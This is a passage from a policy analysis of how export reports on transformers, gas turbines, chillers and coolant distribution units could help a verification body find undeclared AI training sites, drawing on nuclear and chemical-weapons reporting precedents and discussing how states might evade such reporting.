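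We found no sales shares for chillers or CDUs, but Koopmanschap and Barten report which American commercial buildings have cooling equipment. Central chillers serve 3 per cent of the buildings but 19 per cent of the floor space, so a large chiller usually belongs to a large building. Similarly, 43 per cent of buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller buildings. A verification body could look up a chiller's delivery address on a satellite image and see whether the building is big enough to need it.

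The table below lists six candidates with their likely codes in the Harmonized System (HS), which customs services use to classify goods. Customs authorities would have to confirm the codes product by product. The suggested thresholds are a low size at which a unit would be reported and a higher total at which the importing state would be asked about a site.

| Item | Likely HS code | Possible threshold | Main other uses | Data centres' share of world sales |
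|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 8504.23 | Report above 10 MVA; ask from 100 MVA at one site | Grid substations, smelters, railways, wind farms | Perhaps 10% (5–20%) |
| Gas turbines | 8411.82 | Report above 5 MW; ask from 100 MW at one site | Power stations, pipelines, refineries | Perhaps 5% on site; up to 25% including power stations |
| Steam turbines | 8406.81 | Report above 40 MW | Coal, nuclear and gas power stations | No figure found |
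| Large chillers | 8418.69 | Report above 1 MW of cooling; ask from 50 MW at one site | Hospitals, airports, factories, district cooling | No figure found |
| Packaged air conditioners | 8415.82 | None suggested | Shops, offices, schools | No figure found |
| CDUs | Unclear, perhaps 8419.50 | Report above 0.5 MW; ask from 10 MW at one site | Supercomputers, some cryptocurrency mines | No figure found, probably most |

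The codes for power equipment have size limits that happen to suit this purpose. Code 8504.23 covers liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, 8411.82 covers gas turbines above 5 MW, and 8406.81 covers steam turbines above 40 MW. The two cooling codes have no size limit, so customs statistics group a 7 MW chiller with a supermarket's refrigeration plant.

Trade figures based on customs codes can also be misleading. A gas turbine that leaves the factory already coupled to its generator probably counts as a generating set under heading 8502, so it would not appear in the figures for 8411.82. Customs officers may classify CDUs under any of several codes. Mayhew found a similar problem with tritium, which had no code of its own, so public trade data were of little help in tracking it. An AI agreement should therefore define each item by a technical description and give the codes only as guidance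 for customs staff.

The list could leave out packaged air conditioners and steam turbines. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners, so reports about them would make reports on other equipment hard to find. Listing steam turbines would add little because a site that used them would in most cases also have gas turbines, whose exhaust heat is usually used to make the steam. Nuclear power is the exception. Scher and Thiergart point out that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state might supply a hidden site from a military reactor. But the state probably would not import the turbine for that, so listing steam turbines would not help.

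### How likely a reported unit is to serve an AI facility

Suppose that export reports for one year show large transformers going to 1,000 different sites. Suppose also that 100 of these sites are data centres, and that 50 of the data centres are AI facilities. A single transformer report then has a 5 per cent chance of pointing to an AI facility. If the states have declared 49 of the AI facilities and hidden one, the verification body can set aside the declared ones, but it still has 951 sites to ask about to find the hidden one.

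By the same reasoning, a lone gas turbine has a 2 or 3 per cent chance of being at an AI facility. The chance rises to about 5 per cent if nearly all on-site plants are for AI, and to 12 per cent if turbines in power stations that serve data centres also count.

A bundle is a set of different items that go to the same site. Suppose 1,000 sites receive a large transformer, of which 50 are AI facilities and 50 are other data centres. Suppose also that 60 per cent of the data centres import large chillers, but only 2 per cent of the remaining sites do, since a grid substation doesn't need them. Then 78 sites receive both items: 30 AI facilities, 30 other data centres and 18 other sites. The chance that a site is an AI facility rises from 5 per cent if it receives a transformer to 38 per cent if it receives both.

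Coolant distribution units (CDUs) would distinguish AI facilities from other sites even better. If 80 per cent of AI facilities import them, along with 10 per cent of other data centres and about one of the remaining 900 sites, then only 46 sites import CDUs, and 40 of those are AI facilities.

| Reports that match | Sites | Share that are AI facilities | Sites left after removing declared facilities | Chance that the hidden site is among them |
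|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers alone | 1,000 | 5% | 951 | 100% |
| Transformers and chillers | 78 | 38% | About 49 | 60% |
| Transformers and CDUs | 46 | 87% | About 7 | 80% |

With the bundle that includes chillers, the verification body would have to write about 49 letters instead of 951, which a small staff could manage, but it would have a 40 per cent chance of missing the hidden site. The bundle with CDUs looks much better on both measures, but that result is based entirely on assumed figures, and sales data from a few manufacturers could show that they are wrong.

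The share of large transformers that go to data centres is uncertain, but it has only a moderate effect on the result. If the share is 5 per cent instead of 10, a site that imports both transformers and chillers has a 31 per cent chance of being an AI facility, and if it is 20 per cent the chance is 44 per cent. The result depends more on how many ordinary sites import both. If 10 in 100 do so instead of 2, the chance falls to 20 per cent and about 120 sites remain to be explained. Negotiators could find out how common such sites are before agreeing on anything, by taking a year of customs records from a few willing countries and looking up the addresses.

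A more serious objection is that a violator will not buy the same equipment, or buy it in the same way, as an average data centre. It could choose air-cooled servers, which don't need CDUs, or have chillers made domestically. It could also ask the national grid company to order the transformers, and the export report would then name a utility with a hundred substations instead of the data centre. The percentages above are for typical sites, so they will be too optimistic for a site whose owner knows which equipment is reported.

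*AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, addresses a similar problem by combining many weak signs. Its examples include building permits, upgrades to electrical and cooling systems, unusual electricity use, new shell companies, job advertisements, and orders that a buyer has split between several firms. A violator could hide some of these but would find it difficult to hide them all. Export reports could feed into such a system if they record where the equipment will be installed as well as which firm paid for it.

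Items in a bundle may also arrive years apart. Bigica reports that new large turbines will not be available before late 2028, whereas a chiller might arrive within months. The verification body would have to add up deliveries to a site over about three years to see the whole bundle.

### Low or high thresholds

A high threshold keeps the number of reports down but is easy to avoid. If states had to report only transformers above 60 MVA, the owner of the 300 MW site could buy seven 55 MVA units instead of four 110 MVA units and still have a spare, without any of them being reported. The smaller units would cost more for the same capacity and take up more space, but a state hiding a billion-dollar project would accept that.

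Annex II exempts exporters from reporting "zero energy reactors", defined as reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. Mayhew sees two weaknesses in this exemption. Small amounts of plutonium can build up over time, and the definition does not clearly cover a thorium reactor, however large, because such a reactor does not make plutonium. A transformer threshold set in MVA would have the same weaknesses, since a buyer could combine small transformers or use equipment that does the same job but is not a transformer in the usual sense.

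It would be better to set the threshold on a total, as the graphite entry does by counting exports over twelve months. But an exporting state can add up only its own shipments. If one country sent 60 MVA to a site and another sent 50, neither would know that the total had passed 100. Exporters should therefore report every unit above 10 MVA, and the verification body should add up the capacity sent to each site and contact the importing state only when a site passes 100 MVA.

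The 100 MVA figure comes from the compute limit. A 100 MW site with the same chips and cooling as the 300 MW one would need a little over six months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and its operator would want 100 MVA even without spares. At a rougher estimate of one kilowatt per chip, the run would take about four months. Under a stricter limit, the figure would have to be lower, and the verification body would have to ask about many more factories.

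Requiring reports on all transformers of 10 MVA and above would create much more paperwork. Manufacturers already know the rating, serial number and delivery address of every transformer this large, because they build most of them to order and need heavy transport to deliver them. They would probably object more to sharing the customer's address than to filling in the form.

### A list by type or by end use

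Negotiators could instead require reports only on equipment that the buyer intends for an AI facility. This would cut the number of reports by perhaps 95 per cent and exclude purchases for smelters and hospitals. It would also make the list useless for finding hidden sites, because a violator would state another purpose and the exporter might believe it. The United States raised this problem in 1997 about equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use.

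A list by equipment type is better for transformers, turbines and chillers. The report could still include the declared end use, since the verification body could check it and disprove a false statement. For example, a buyer who declared a "railway substation" at an address ten kilometres from any railway would have to explain the discrepancy.

The list could define CDUs by their design, because they are built to connect to server racks and have fittings that anyone can inspect. It could describe them as units designed to circulate coolant through computing equipment, above a given heat capacity. This would also cover CDUs for supercomputers, but there are few enough supercomputers for a verification body to know each one.

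The list needs a separate entry for second-hand equipment. Bigica describes how the American company Hallador Energy bought 460 MW of unused Siemens turbines from another energy company in June 2026 because new ones were so hard to get. GE Vernova is already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). A violator in a hurry would almost have to look at the resale market, where the seller may be a bankrupt power company with no export department. The state that the equipment leaves should report the export, whoever made the equipment and however old it is.

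A first list could cover only transformers, gas turbines and CDUs. Large chillers could be added if a trial on customs records shows that few ordinary sites import them alongside transformers.

### How changes since 2024 would date the list

A list written in 2024 might reasonably have covered only large transformers and air-cooled chillers. Since then, on-site gas power has grown from a stopgap into a project pipeline of 47 GW in the United States alone, with suppliers that few people would have thought to list. Bigica mentions FTAI Aviation, which converts retired jet engines into generators for data centres, and Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that is building its own turbine. A retired jet engine would probably cross the border under the code for aircraft engines and be converted into a generator only after it arrived. Some smaller sites use gas-fuelled piston engines, which turbine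 codes don't cover.

Cooling equipment has changed faster than transformers and turbines. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. Coolant distribution units went from a specialist product to a standard one over roughly the same period. By the time an agreement is in force, manufacturers may have built the pumps and heat exchangers into the racks, leaving no separate unit to report.

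The IEA reports that data centres are also shifting towards distributing power inside the building as high-voltage direct current. Operators may come to use solid-state transformers, which convert the voltage with power electronics and could count as converters under customs rules. The large transformers at the grid connection would remain for now, because the grid runs on alternating current, but the smaller ones near the servers might disappear. Batteries could also be added to the list. The load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, and the IEA thinks operators could install 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030 for this and other needs. Grid companies buy the same batteries, so batteries would be another merely indicative item.

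The thresholds would go out of date even if transformers, turbines and cooling units stayed the same, because chips are becoming more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. At that rate, work that needs 100 MW today would need about 24 MW in three years and less than 10 MW in five, even without better algorithms. The total at which the verification body asks about a site would have to fall from 100 MVA to about 25 MVA within three years, and the body would then have to query many ordinary factories as well.

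## Estimating how much of the equipment crosses a border

Equipment goes unreported when the factory and its customer are in the same country, even if the list of equipment is well chosen. How much goes unreported for this reason varies widely between states. The United States imports about four-fifths of its large transformers, the Gulf states probably import most of theirs, and China imports almost none. The pattern is different for gas turbines because the United States has large turbine factories of its own.

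The trade data are best for transformers above 10 MVA, which have their own customs code. The Observatory of Economic Complexity (OEC) page *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* puts world trade in them at $6.56 billion in 2023, 44 per cent more than in 2022. The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) gives $13.5 billion for the same year and apparently the same product. In both sources, China supplies about a quarter. A quarter of the IEA's total would be $3.4 billion, but the scale on its chart of exporters stops at $2 billion. The IEA may have counted every transformer twice by adding imports to exports, so the OEC's lower total looks safer.

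Dividing these sums by the price of a transformer gives an estimate of how many were traded. CleanTechnica's *US Hydropower Faces Supply Chain Challenges With Large Power Transformers* (2026), a summary of a report by an American national laboratory, gives a price of up to $10 million per unit. At $10 million each, about 650 transformers would have crossed a border in 2023. Most are smaller and cheaper. If the average price were $2 million, which is a guess, the number would be about 3,300. A verification body could read 3,300 reports a year without a large staff.

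### Large transformers, state by state

The table gives trade in transformers above 10 MVA. The figures are OEC's for 2023, except for an older one from the trade-data page *United Arab Emirates*. Where OEC publishes a country's trade balance but only its exports or its imports, the missing figure is calculated from the other two, so the small amounts are approximate.

| State | Imports | Exports | Domestic production |
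|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $1.91 billion | About $20 million | Met about 20% of demand in 2025 |
| China | Less than about $10 million | $1.55 billion | About 60% of the world's transformers of all sizes |
| Saudi Arabia | $267 million | About $15 million | No figure found |
| United Arab Emirates | $123 million in 2019 | No figure found | No figure found |
| India | No figure found | No figure found | Several makers, no total found |
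| United Kingdom | $217 million | About $23 million | No figure found |
| South Korea | About $6 million | $523 million | No total found |

The American production figure comes from *Solving the Gridlock*, a policy paper by the American energy research organisation RMI. RMI may have derived it from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that imports made up 80 per cent of the supply of power transformers in 2025, which implies the same domestic share. CleanTechnica lists "80% import reliance" among the industry's problems, but this is a different figure, which it explains as the factories' dependence on foreign raw materials such as electrical steel and copper.

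The imported share of equipment can be hard to estimate. For the smaller transformers on local networks, Wood Mackenzie estimates that imports make up half of American supply, while the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* puts the share at 25 to 30 per cent. Most of these transformers would be below a 10 MVA reporting threshold anyway.

According to the IEA, the United States buys its large transformers mainly from Mexico, Europe and South Korea. *Liquid Dielectric Transformers, Power> 10,000 Kva*, from Mexico's Ministry of Economy, puts Mexican exports at $747 million in 2024. If these suppliers joined a data exchange, their reports would cover the transformers for most new grid connections at large American sites.

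That coverage will probably shrink. In April 2026 the White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) called for an affordable and reliable domestic supply of energy, and RMI describes it as a step towards making more grid equipment in America. Siemens Energy aims to add American transformer capacity by 2027. Imports could be well below 80 per cent of supply by the time an agreement is in force.

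A violator in the United States could also avoid imports today, at little extra cost. RMI estimates that American transformers cost 10 to 25 per cent more than imported ones. For four units at $10 million each, that would add $4 million to $10 million, compared with nearly $6 billion for the chips for a 300 MW site at the price in the MIRI draft. Delay would be a bigger obstacle than price, since a large transformer may take up to four years to arrive.

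China is at the other extreme. *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026) reports that China makes about 60 per cent of the world's transformers and exported 64.6 billion yuan's worth in 2025, 36 per cent more than in 2024. This total is a poor guide to exports of large units. *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (People's Daily, 2026) gives an average export price of about 205,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so most of the roughly 315,000 transformers exported must have been far too small for a site's grid connection.

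OEC's figures for large units are more useful. Even if Chinese buyers spent only as much on domestic transformers as foreigners spent on Chinese ones, imports would have been less than 1 per cent of their purchases in 2023. The real share is probably lower, because China's own grid is so large. The trade-data page *China* gives imports of $103 million in 2019, which suggests that either imports have fallen steeply since then or the two sources count differently. By the same calculation, $103 million would be only about 6 per cent of purchases.

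The missing figure for the Gulf is domestic production. Saudi Arabia was the world's third-largest importer of large transformers in 2023, and OEC data show that the Emirates' imports grew by $107 million that year. CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturers, cites the research firm PTR as saying that North America and the Middle East and Africa are the most undersupplied markets. Saudi exports of about $15 million might come from a local factory or from traders reselling imported units.

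India probably imports a small share of its transformers, but the evidence is indirect. The IEA mentions two Indian makers with fast-growing sales and lists India among Africa's main suppliers. The import share would be easier to estimate for Britain and South Korea. British net imports of $194 million suggest that foreign governments would report many of the transformers for a new British site. They would report almost none for a South Korean site, because Korean buyers rarely import large transformers.

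### Turbines and chillers

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries dominate the supply of gas turbines. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* counts 44 assembly plants belonging to 26 manufacturers and puts the three companies' share of world capacity at about 66 per cent. Argus Media puts their share of orders since 2015 for the heavy-duty turbines used in power stations at about 90 per cent. BloombergNEF expects total capacity to grow from about 67 GW a year now to 102 GW a year by 2030. Thunder Said Energy's *Gas turbines and CHP technology leaders* gives a similar current total of 70 GW, from 25 factories.

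A hidden site would be more likely to buy mid-size machines of 16 or 50 MW, and more companies make those. By BloombergNEF's figures, smaller industrial turbines and turbines derived from jet engines will make up 28 per cent of capacity in 2030, or about 29 GW a year. Solar Turbines, Caterpillar's American subsidiary, is expanding by nearly 80 per cent.

A search found no recent figures for turbine production and imports by country, so the shares estimated here are rougher than those for transformers. American buyers can order from several domestic makers. GE Vernova plans to make 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028, splitting the new capacity between South Carolina and France, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. None of the manufacturers that BloombergNEF names is based in the Gulf, so the Gulf states probably import nearly all their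 turbines, unless a foreign maker assembles some there.

An operator trying to hide a site in the United States would probably need imported transformers to connect to the grid, and a foreign government would report them. If the operator generated power on site with American turbines instead, it could avoid export reports for all of its power equipment. In China, either method would avoid most reports.

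Figures for large chillers are missing, and even complete trade statistics wouldn't show how many cross a border, because chillers fall under a catch-all customs code. Well-known makers include Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin, but without market shares it is impossible to say which governments would hold most of the reports. These gaps are another reason to leave chillers off the first list.

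| Equipment | Leading or well-known makers, with home state |
|---|---|
| Large transformers | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland, Japanese-owned), Siemens Energy (Germany), HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung (South Korea), TBEA and China XD (China), Astor (Türkiye) |
| Heavy gas turbines | GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan), Doosan Enerbility (South Korea), Ansaldo Energia (Italy) |
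| Mid-size gas turbines | Solar Turbines and Baker Hughes (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany) |
| Large chillers | Carrier (United States), Trane and Johnson Controls (run from the United States, registered in Ireland), Daikin (Japan) |

### The factory's location decides who reports

A maker's home state has an export to report only if the equipment leaves that state's territory. Hitachi Energy, for example, makes transformers in South Boston, Virginia. Transformer Technology's *Hitachi Energy Breaks Ground on Largest U.S. Large Power Transformer Plant* (2026) describes a $457 million expansion there, and E&E News' *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory* says the new plant will start work in the second half of 2028. If that plant supplies a data centre in Ohio, neither Switzerland, Japan nor the United States will have an export to report.

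Whether a product is reported can also depend on which of a company's factories ships it. If GE Vernova ships a turbine from its French factory to Texas, France has to report it, although the maker is American. A turbine from its South Carolina factory crosses no border, so there is no report. A buyer who wanted to avoid the report could ask for delivery from South Carolina, and the request would look like an ordinary preference for a nearby factory.

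In China, foreign turbine makers work through local partners. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks power plants, finds that GE Vernova supplies 39 per cent of the turbines for gas plants under construction in China, either directly or through its joint venture with Harbin Electric. The figure does not separate imported turbines from those assembled locally. If most come from the joint venture, few complete turbines cross the border even though the technology is American.

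An agreement could recover some of this information by listing parts. BloombergNEF identifies two production bottlenecks, large forgings and the single-crystal blades that withstand the hottest gas in the turbine. The verification body could use a report of blades arriving at a Chinese assembly plant to estimate roughly how many turbines the plant could make, if the body knew how many blades go into each. The report would not show where the finished turbines went.

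Chinese firms also make equipment abroad. A machine-generated summary on the page of Caixin Global's *China's Power Equipment Exports Jump 26%* (2026) describes a $182 million American contract for gas-turbine generators that a subsidiary of the Chinese company Jereh won. Jereh has had a manufacturing base in the United States since 2008. Whether China would report these generators depends on where the company builds them.

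Negotiators should therefore count factories by country when they decide whose participation matters most. The five leading exporters of large transformers in 2023 were China, South Korea, Mexico, Türkiye and Germany, whose governments could report about half the trade by value. OEC's measure of concentration suggests that about 18 countries account for most of it. Negotiators working from a list of makers' home countries could easily overlook Mexico, which matters a great deal for the United States. Fewer governments would report on turbines, and France would be one of them because GE Vernova has a factory there.

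### The same site in China and in the Gulf

Suppose a company builds the 300 MW site from the earlier equipment estimate twice, once in China and once in a Gulf state. The table shows the share of each kind of equipment that export reports would cover if every supplier state took part. Only China's transformer figure comes directly from trade data. The Gulf transformer figure uses the American import share as a proxy, because PTR describes the two markets as similarly short of local supply. The other figures are assumptions to show how the comparison works.

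| Equipment | China | Gulf state |
|---|---|---|
| 4 large transformers | Under 1% | 80% |
| 25–32 gas turbines, if on site | 20% | 90% |
| 42 large chillers | 5% | 50% |
| 154 CDUs | 10% | 90% |
| Average for a grid-supplied site | About 5% | About 73% |
| Average for a site with its own turbines | About 12% | About 77% |

The averages give each kind of equipment the same weight, because otherwise the 154 CDUs would dominate them. They leave out turbines at the grid-supplied site and large transformers at the other. If the Gulf state imported only half of its transformers, the average for its grid-supplied site would fall to 63 per cent. The gap between the two countries would remain even if these assumptions were fairly far off.

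The 80 per cent is better understood as the chance that an ordinary buyer in the Gulf orders from abroad than as the share of one site's transformers that would appear in the reports. The operator would probably order all four transformers from one maker, so either all of them would appear or none would.

Someone hiding a site has more reason than an ordinary buyer to choose domestic equipment. In China the operator could buy every item from a domestic maker without attracting notice, because nearly everyone else does the same. In a Gulf country that imported 95 per cent of its transformers, the operator could still avoid importing one if a single local factory could build a 110 MVA unit. The verification body would therefore need to know what Gulf factories can build, which it can't learn from import statistics alone.

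### Adding factory output and domestic deliveries

The obvious remedy is to have states report equipment made at home, following the idea behind Annex I. The least burdensome version would be a yearly total for each factory, as the Additional Protocol requires for centrifuge parts. The verification body could then subtract exports from production, add imports, and calculate how much transformer capacity remained in the state.

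Such totals would be too coarse to reveal one site. If American imports of $1.91 billion are four-fifths of the market, domestic factories sell about $480 million of transformers a year, or 240 units at the guessed price of $2 million each. The four transformers for a 300 MW site would be less than 2 per cent of that. If China exports a tenth of the large transformers it makes, which is also a guess, it delivers about 7,000 a year at home, and four missing units would be about 0.06 per cent of those. Ordinary differences in when factories count a sale would hide a gap that small.

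Yearly totals would still show which states could equip a site without importing anything. For a Gulf state, this may be the most useful fact the remedy could provide. The totals could include the size of the largest transformer each factory can make. Manufacturers would lose little by disclosing this, since they probably advertise it already.

To find individual sites, the verification body would need a report of each domestic delivery, with the same details as an export report. In principle, this would raise coverage in China from about 5 per cent of new equipment on the list to nearly all of it. It would also triple the paperwork, since China's 7,000 domestic deliveries would be added to about 3,300 international shipments.

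Adding reports of domestic deliveries improves coverage, but these reports are less reliable than export reports because they come from the state that might be hiding a data centre. A government that would conceal an AI facility would probably also omit the facility's transformers from its reports. Export reports come from another state, which usually has no reason to lie.

But the omission would take more work than deleting four lines. According to the IEA, transformer factories need specialised drying ovens and high-power testing laboratories, so a whole factory would be hard to hide. At a declared factory, inspectors could compare delivery records with serial numbers and test results. To hide transformers, the factory would also have to falsify its test log, and the engineers who ran the tests would know about the missing units.

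Records of electrical steel could help reveal an undeclared transformer factory. This steel forms a transformer's core and accounts for more than a fifth of its cost. RMI counts only two commercial suppliers in the United States, so American factories' purchases should be fairly easy to trace. The check would be weaker in China, which makes about a third of the world's supply and does not need to import it. Neither country's records would be precise enough to reveal four missing transformers.

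Domestic delivery reports would also be far more intrusive than export reports, because together they would gradually map a country's power grid, including the substations that supply military bases. CleanTechnica puts the wait for a typical 100 MVA transformer at two and a half to three years, and for the highest-voltage units at up to five. Anyone who stole the reports could work out which substations would take longest to repair after an attack. Leaving out deliveries to grid companies would reduce this danger, but a violator could then order equipment through a grid company.

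A compromise would be to leave the addresses with the manufacturers. Each factory would send the verification body a yearly list of serial numbers and capacities, and the body would pick some at random and ask where they had gone. If a hidden site's four transformers were on the list and the body checked 5 per cent of the entries, it would have a 19 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Checking 20 per cent would raise this to 59 per cent. At that rate, the United States would need about 50 checks a year, which is manageable, but China would need about 1,400.

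Even this system would miss some transformers because they change hands long after delivery. RMI suggests that the US government could create a "virtual strategic transformer reserve" to even out demand. If a state took transformers from such a reserve for a hidden site, no factory would record a new delivery. The agreement would have to require reports when transformers leave a reserve or a utility sells a spare.

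Turbines are a better place to start than transformers. BloombergNEF counts 44 turbine assembly plants, few enough for inspectors to visit every one within a year, and a list of turbine deliveries would reveal much less about the grid than a list of transformer deliveries. Domestic turbine reports would also close much of the gap in the United States, where a site with its own turbines could otherwise avoid the reports on imported transformers. The reports would have to cover firms that convert retired jet engines, since a violator who could not buy a new turbine unnoticed might buy a converted engine instead.

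## Matching export reports against what recipients declare

Whichever deliveries an AI agreement covers, the verification body has to compare what suppliers report sending with what recipients declare. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which exporting and importing states both declare their trade in listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations and finds that they disagree in about 70 per cent of the cases large enough to count. An exchange of equipment data could produce far fewer disagreements, but that depends on routine decisions about forms and dates.

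### The two forms

The United States already has a form for reporting exports under the Additional Protocol, and most of it would suit transformers. Firms are to fill in a separate Form AP-M for each export, according to the *Report Handbook for Sites of IAEA-Selected Facilities* (2011), which covers Department of Commerce and Nuclear Regulatory Commission forms. The fields on Form AP-M are much the same as those in the IAEA's guidelines, but a firm may enter a model number instead of a serial number.

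An AI agreement should require serial numbers in export reports, since dozens of identical transformers could share a model number. The report also needs the maker's name, because two makers might use the same serial number. The exporter should add the countries the unit will pass through, the buyer's stated purpose, and whether the unit is second-hand.

The facility declaration needs more work because the register in the MIRI draft focuses on chips, while matching requires details of a site's power supply and cooling. The two forms could contain the following.

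| Subject | Export report | Facility declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Item | List entry, maker and serial number | The same for every listed item on the site, including spares |
| Size | Rating in MVA, MW or cooling capacity | Full load of the site, grid connection and on-site generation |
| Place | Address and coordinates of the place of use, countries of transit | Coordinates and site boundary |
| Parties | Buyer and the organisation that will use the item | Owner and operator |
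| Dates | Day the item left the territory | Arrival of each item, first power, planned expansions |
| Purpose | End use stated by the buyer | Number and type of chips, cooling method |
| Changes | New, used or converted; corrections to earlier reports | Equipment removed since the last declaration, and where it went |

Without the last row, a state could import six transformers for a declared site, list them all, and later move two to a hidden site.

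Most imported transformers will never appear in a facility declaration, because they go to substations and factories. The recipient could report these in a routine import report that gives the serial number, date of arrival and location. The American Form AP-N, which a firm fills in when the IAEA asks about an import, has much the same content. The firm gives the building, the room if necessary, and the item's arrival date.

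The paperwork should be manageable. The Handbook estimates that about 129 respondents spend a total of 844 hours a year on American reporting under the protocol, or six and a half hours each, at a combined cost of $43,205. A large transformer maker would file many more export reports than a typical nuclear firm, but it could copy most of the entries from its order records.

### Order, shipment or start-up

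Reporting at the time of order would give the earliest warning. Buyers order a typical 100 MVA transformer two and a half to three years before delivery, so the verification body could look at the site before construction began. But buyers cancel orders, resell equipment and change where it will go. Turbine makers also take reservations that are not yet firm orders, and governments would have to agree on which of these to report. Companies would probably resist early reports most, because competitors would learn from a leak where a rival plans to build.

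Start-up has the opposite problem, because the place of use is certain by then but the chips may be running within days. The exporting state may also not know the start-up date, since a transformer can be stored for a year before anyone connects it.

Shipment is the best time for the main report because it happens on a single day, it usually leaves a customs record, and the maker knows the delivery address. The recipient can give the start-up date in its facility declaration. For large turbines, which few companies make, suppliers could also report firm orders and update those reports if the buyer or site changes.

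The MIRI draft's rule of 14 days' notice for chip transfers would also be useful for equipment exports. The verification body could then order satellite images of the delivery address before and after a transformer arrived.

### How late the reports would arrive

The Additional Protocol gives a state 60 days from the end of each quarter to report its exports. A shipment that leaves on 1 January can therefore go unreported until 30 May, 149 days later, and for one that leaves on 1 July the delay can reach 151 days. American firms must send their forms to the Department of Commerce within 15 days of the quarter's end, which leaves the government 45 days to check them and pass them on. If the Agency then asks the recipient to confirm the import, it may wait another 60 days, so the answer could come about 210 days after the shipment.

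If suppliers report only shipments, the 150 days should be compared with the time between shipment and the end of a forbidden training run. The wait for the transformer can be much longer, up to three years, but it gives the verification body no warning because suppliers don't report the order.

Suppose a 300 MW site is ready except for its transformers, which leave the factory on 1 January. Shipping takes six weeks, and the operator takes four months to install and test them. The chips start running on about 12 June and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in mid-August. The export report arrives on 30 May, less than two weeks before the chips start running, and the recipient's answer arrives on 29 July, about two weeks before they reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The verification body would have hardly any time to visit the site.

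This is a fast schedule. The protocol's timetable would be quick enough if the transformers arrived a year before the chips, which is plausible for a site built from nothing. But a violator can choose the fast schedule, so the agreement should set a shorter reporting timetable. Monthly reports due 15 days after the end of the month would cut the maximum delay to 45 days. If recipients then had 15 days to answer questions, the verification body would have their answers by 2 March, more than three months before the chips started.

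Some governments would miss such deadlines. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states 90 days after the end of the calendar year, so a shipment in early January may go unreported for almost 15 months. Even so, the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 21 states that filed late for 2024, out of 90 that had something to declare. Ten of the 21 filed before the end of April, including Belgium, which was one day late. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline.

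Three of the late states, Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman, are in the Gulf, where most large electrical equipment is probably imported. The United Arab Emirates met the deadline for 2024 but is missing from the list of states that met it for 2025. None of this suggests that these states were hiding anything, and the OPCW (2025) reports that overall punctuality has improved since 2020. But when a country's return is missing, every shipment to it looks unconfirmed. The verification body should list late returns separately so that they do not inflate the count of discrepancies.

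### How often the chemical declarations disagree

The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with hardly any peaceful uses, while Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses, some in very large amounts. For each chemical in Schedules 2 and 3, a state declares how much it exported to and imported from each country during the year.

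According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), a discrepancy occurs when one state declares an export above the threshold and the other declares no import, or when both declare the trade but their amounts differ by more than the threshold. The OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures Regarding the Collection and Declaration* (2017) gives thresholds ranging from one kilogram for the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2 to 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

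| Year of the trade | Declared transfers | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | Share | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% | 92 |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% | 94 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% | 89 |

The 2019 figures come from the Stimson Center, the 2022 figures from the OPCW's report on its work in 2023, and the 2023 figures from its report on 2024 (OPCW, 2025). That last report came out in November 2025, so the newest figures cover trade from nearly two years earlier. The OPCW's April 2026 note covers only the deadlines.

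With a discrepancy rate of 70 per cent, the system has in one sense failed, because the OPCW can learn very little from a disagreement if most pairs of figures disagree every year. But the rate is partly a result of how the OPCW counts. When transfers below the threshold are included, the rate is 35 per cent of all declared transfers. Each transfer also appears to be a whole year's trade in one chemical between two countries, so one wrong entry can cause a mismatch in the total even if a dozen other shipments were reported correctly.

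These reports do not show how many discrepancies the states later explained, or whether any led to the discovery of a diverted chemical. They therefore provide a lot of evidence about false alarms but none about whether matching reports detects diversion.

The discrepancy rate has also changed little. In 2013 a conference of the convention's members asked for the causes of the discrepancies. In 2017 the customs system introduced separate HS codes for the 33 most traded chemicals on the schedules, which should have made them easier to identify. But the rate for 2023 was almost the same as for 2019, and the Stimson Center describes the years before 2019 as similar. Some states may have been slow to adopt the new codes, but negotiators should not expect a good customs code for CDUs to reduce discrepancies much by itself.

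For Schedule 1 chemicals, by contrast, the sending and receiving states each notify the OPCW of every individual transfer. Both sides notified and declared 28 of the 29 transfers for 2023 and 9 of the 10 for 2022. Over the two years, 37 of 39 transfers matched, or 95 per cent.

In both unmatched cases, only the receiving state had reported the transfer. The Additional Protocol would have missed them, because its import confirmations depend on the exporter's report. Two cases are not many, but they strengthen the argument for routine import reports.

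### Why honest reports disagree

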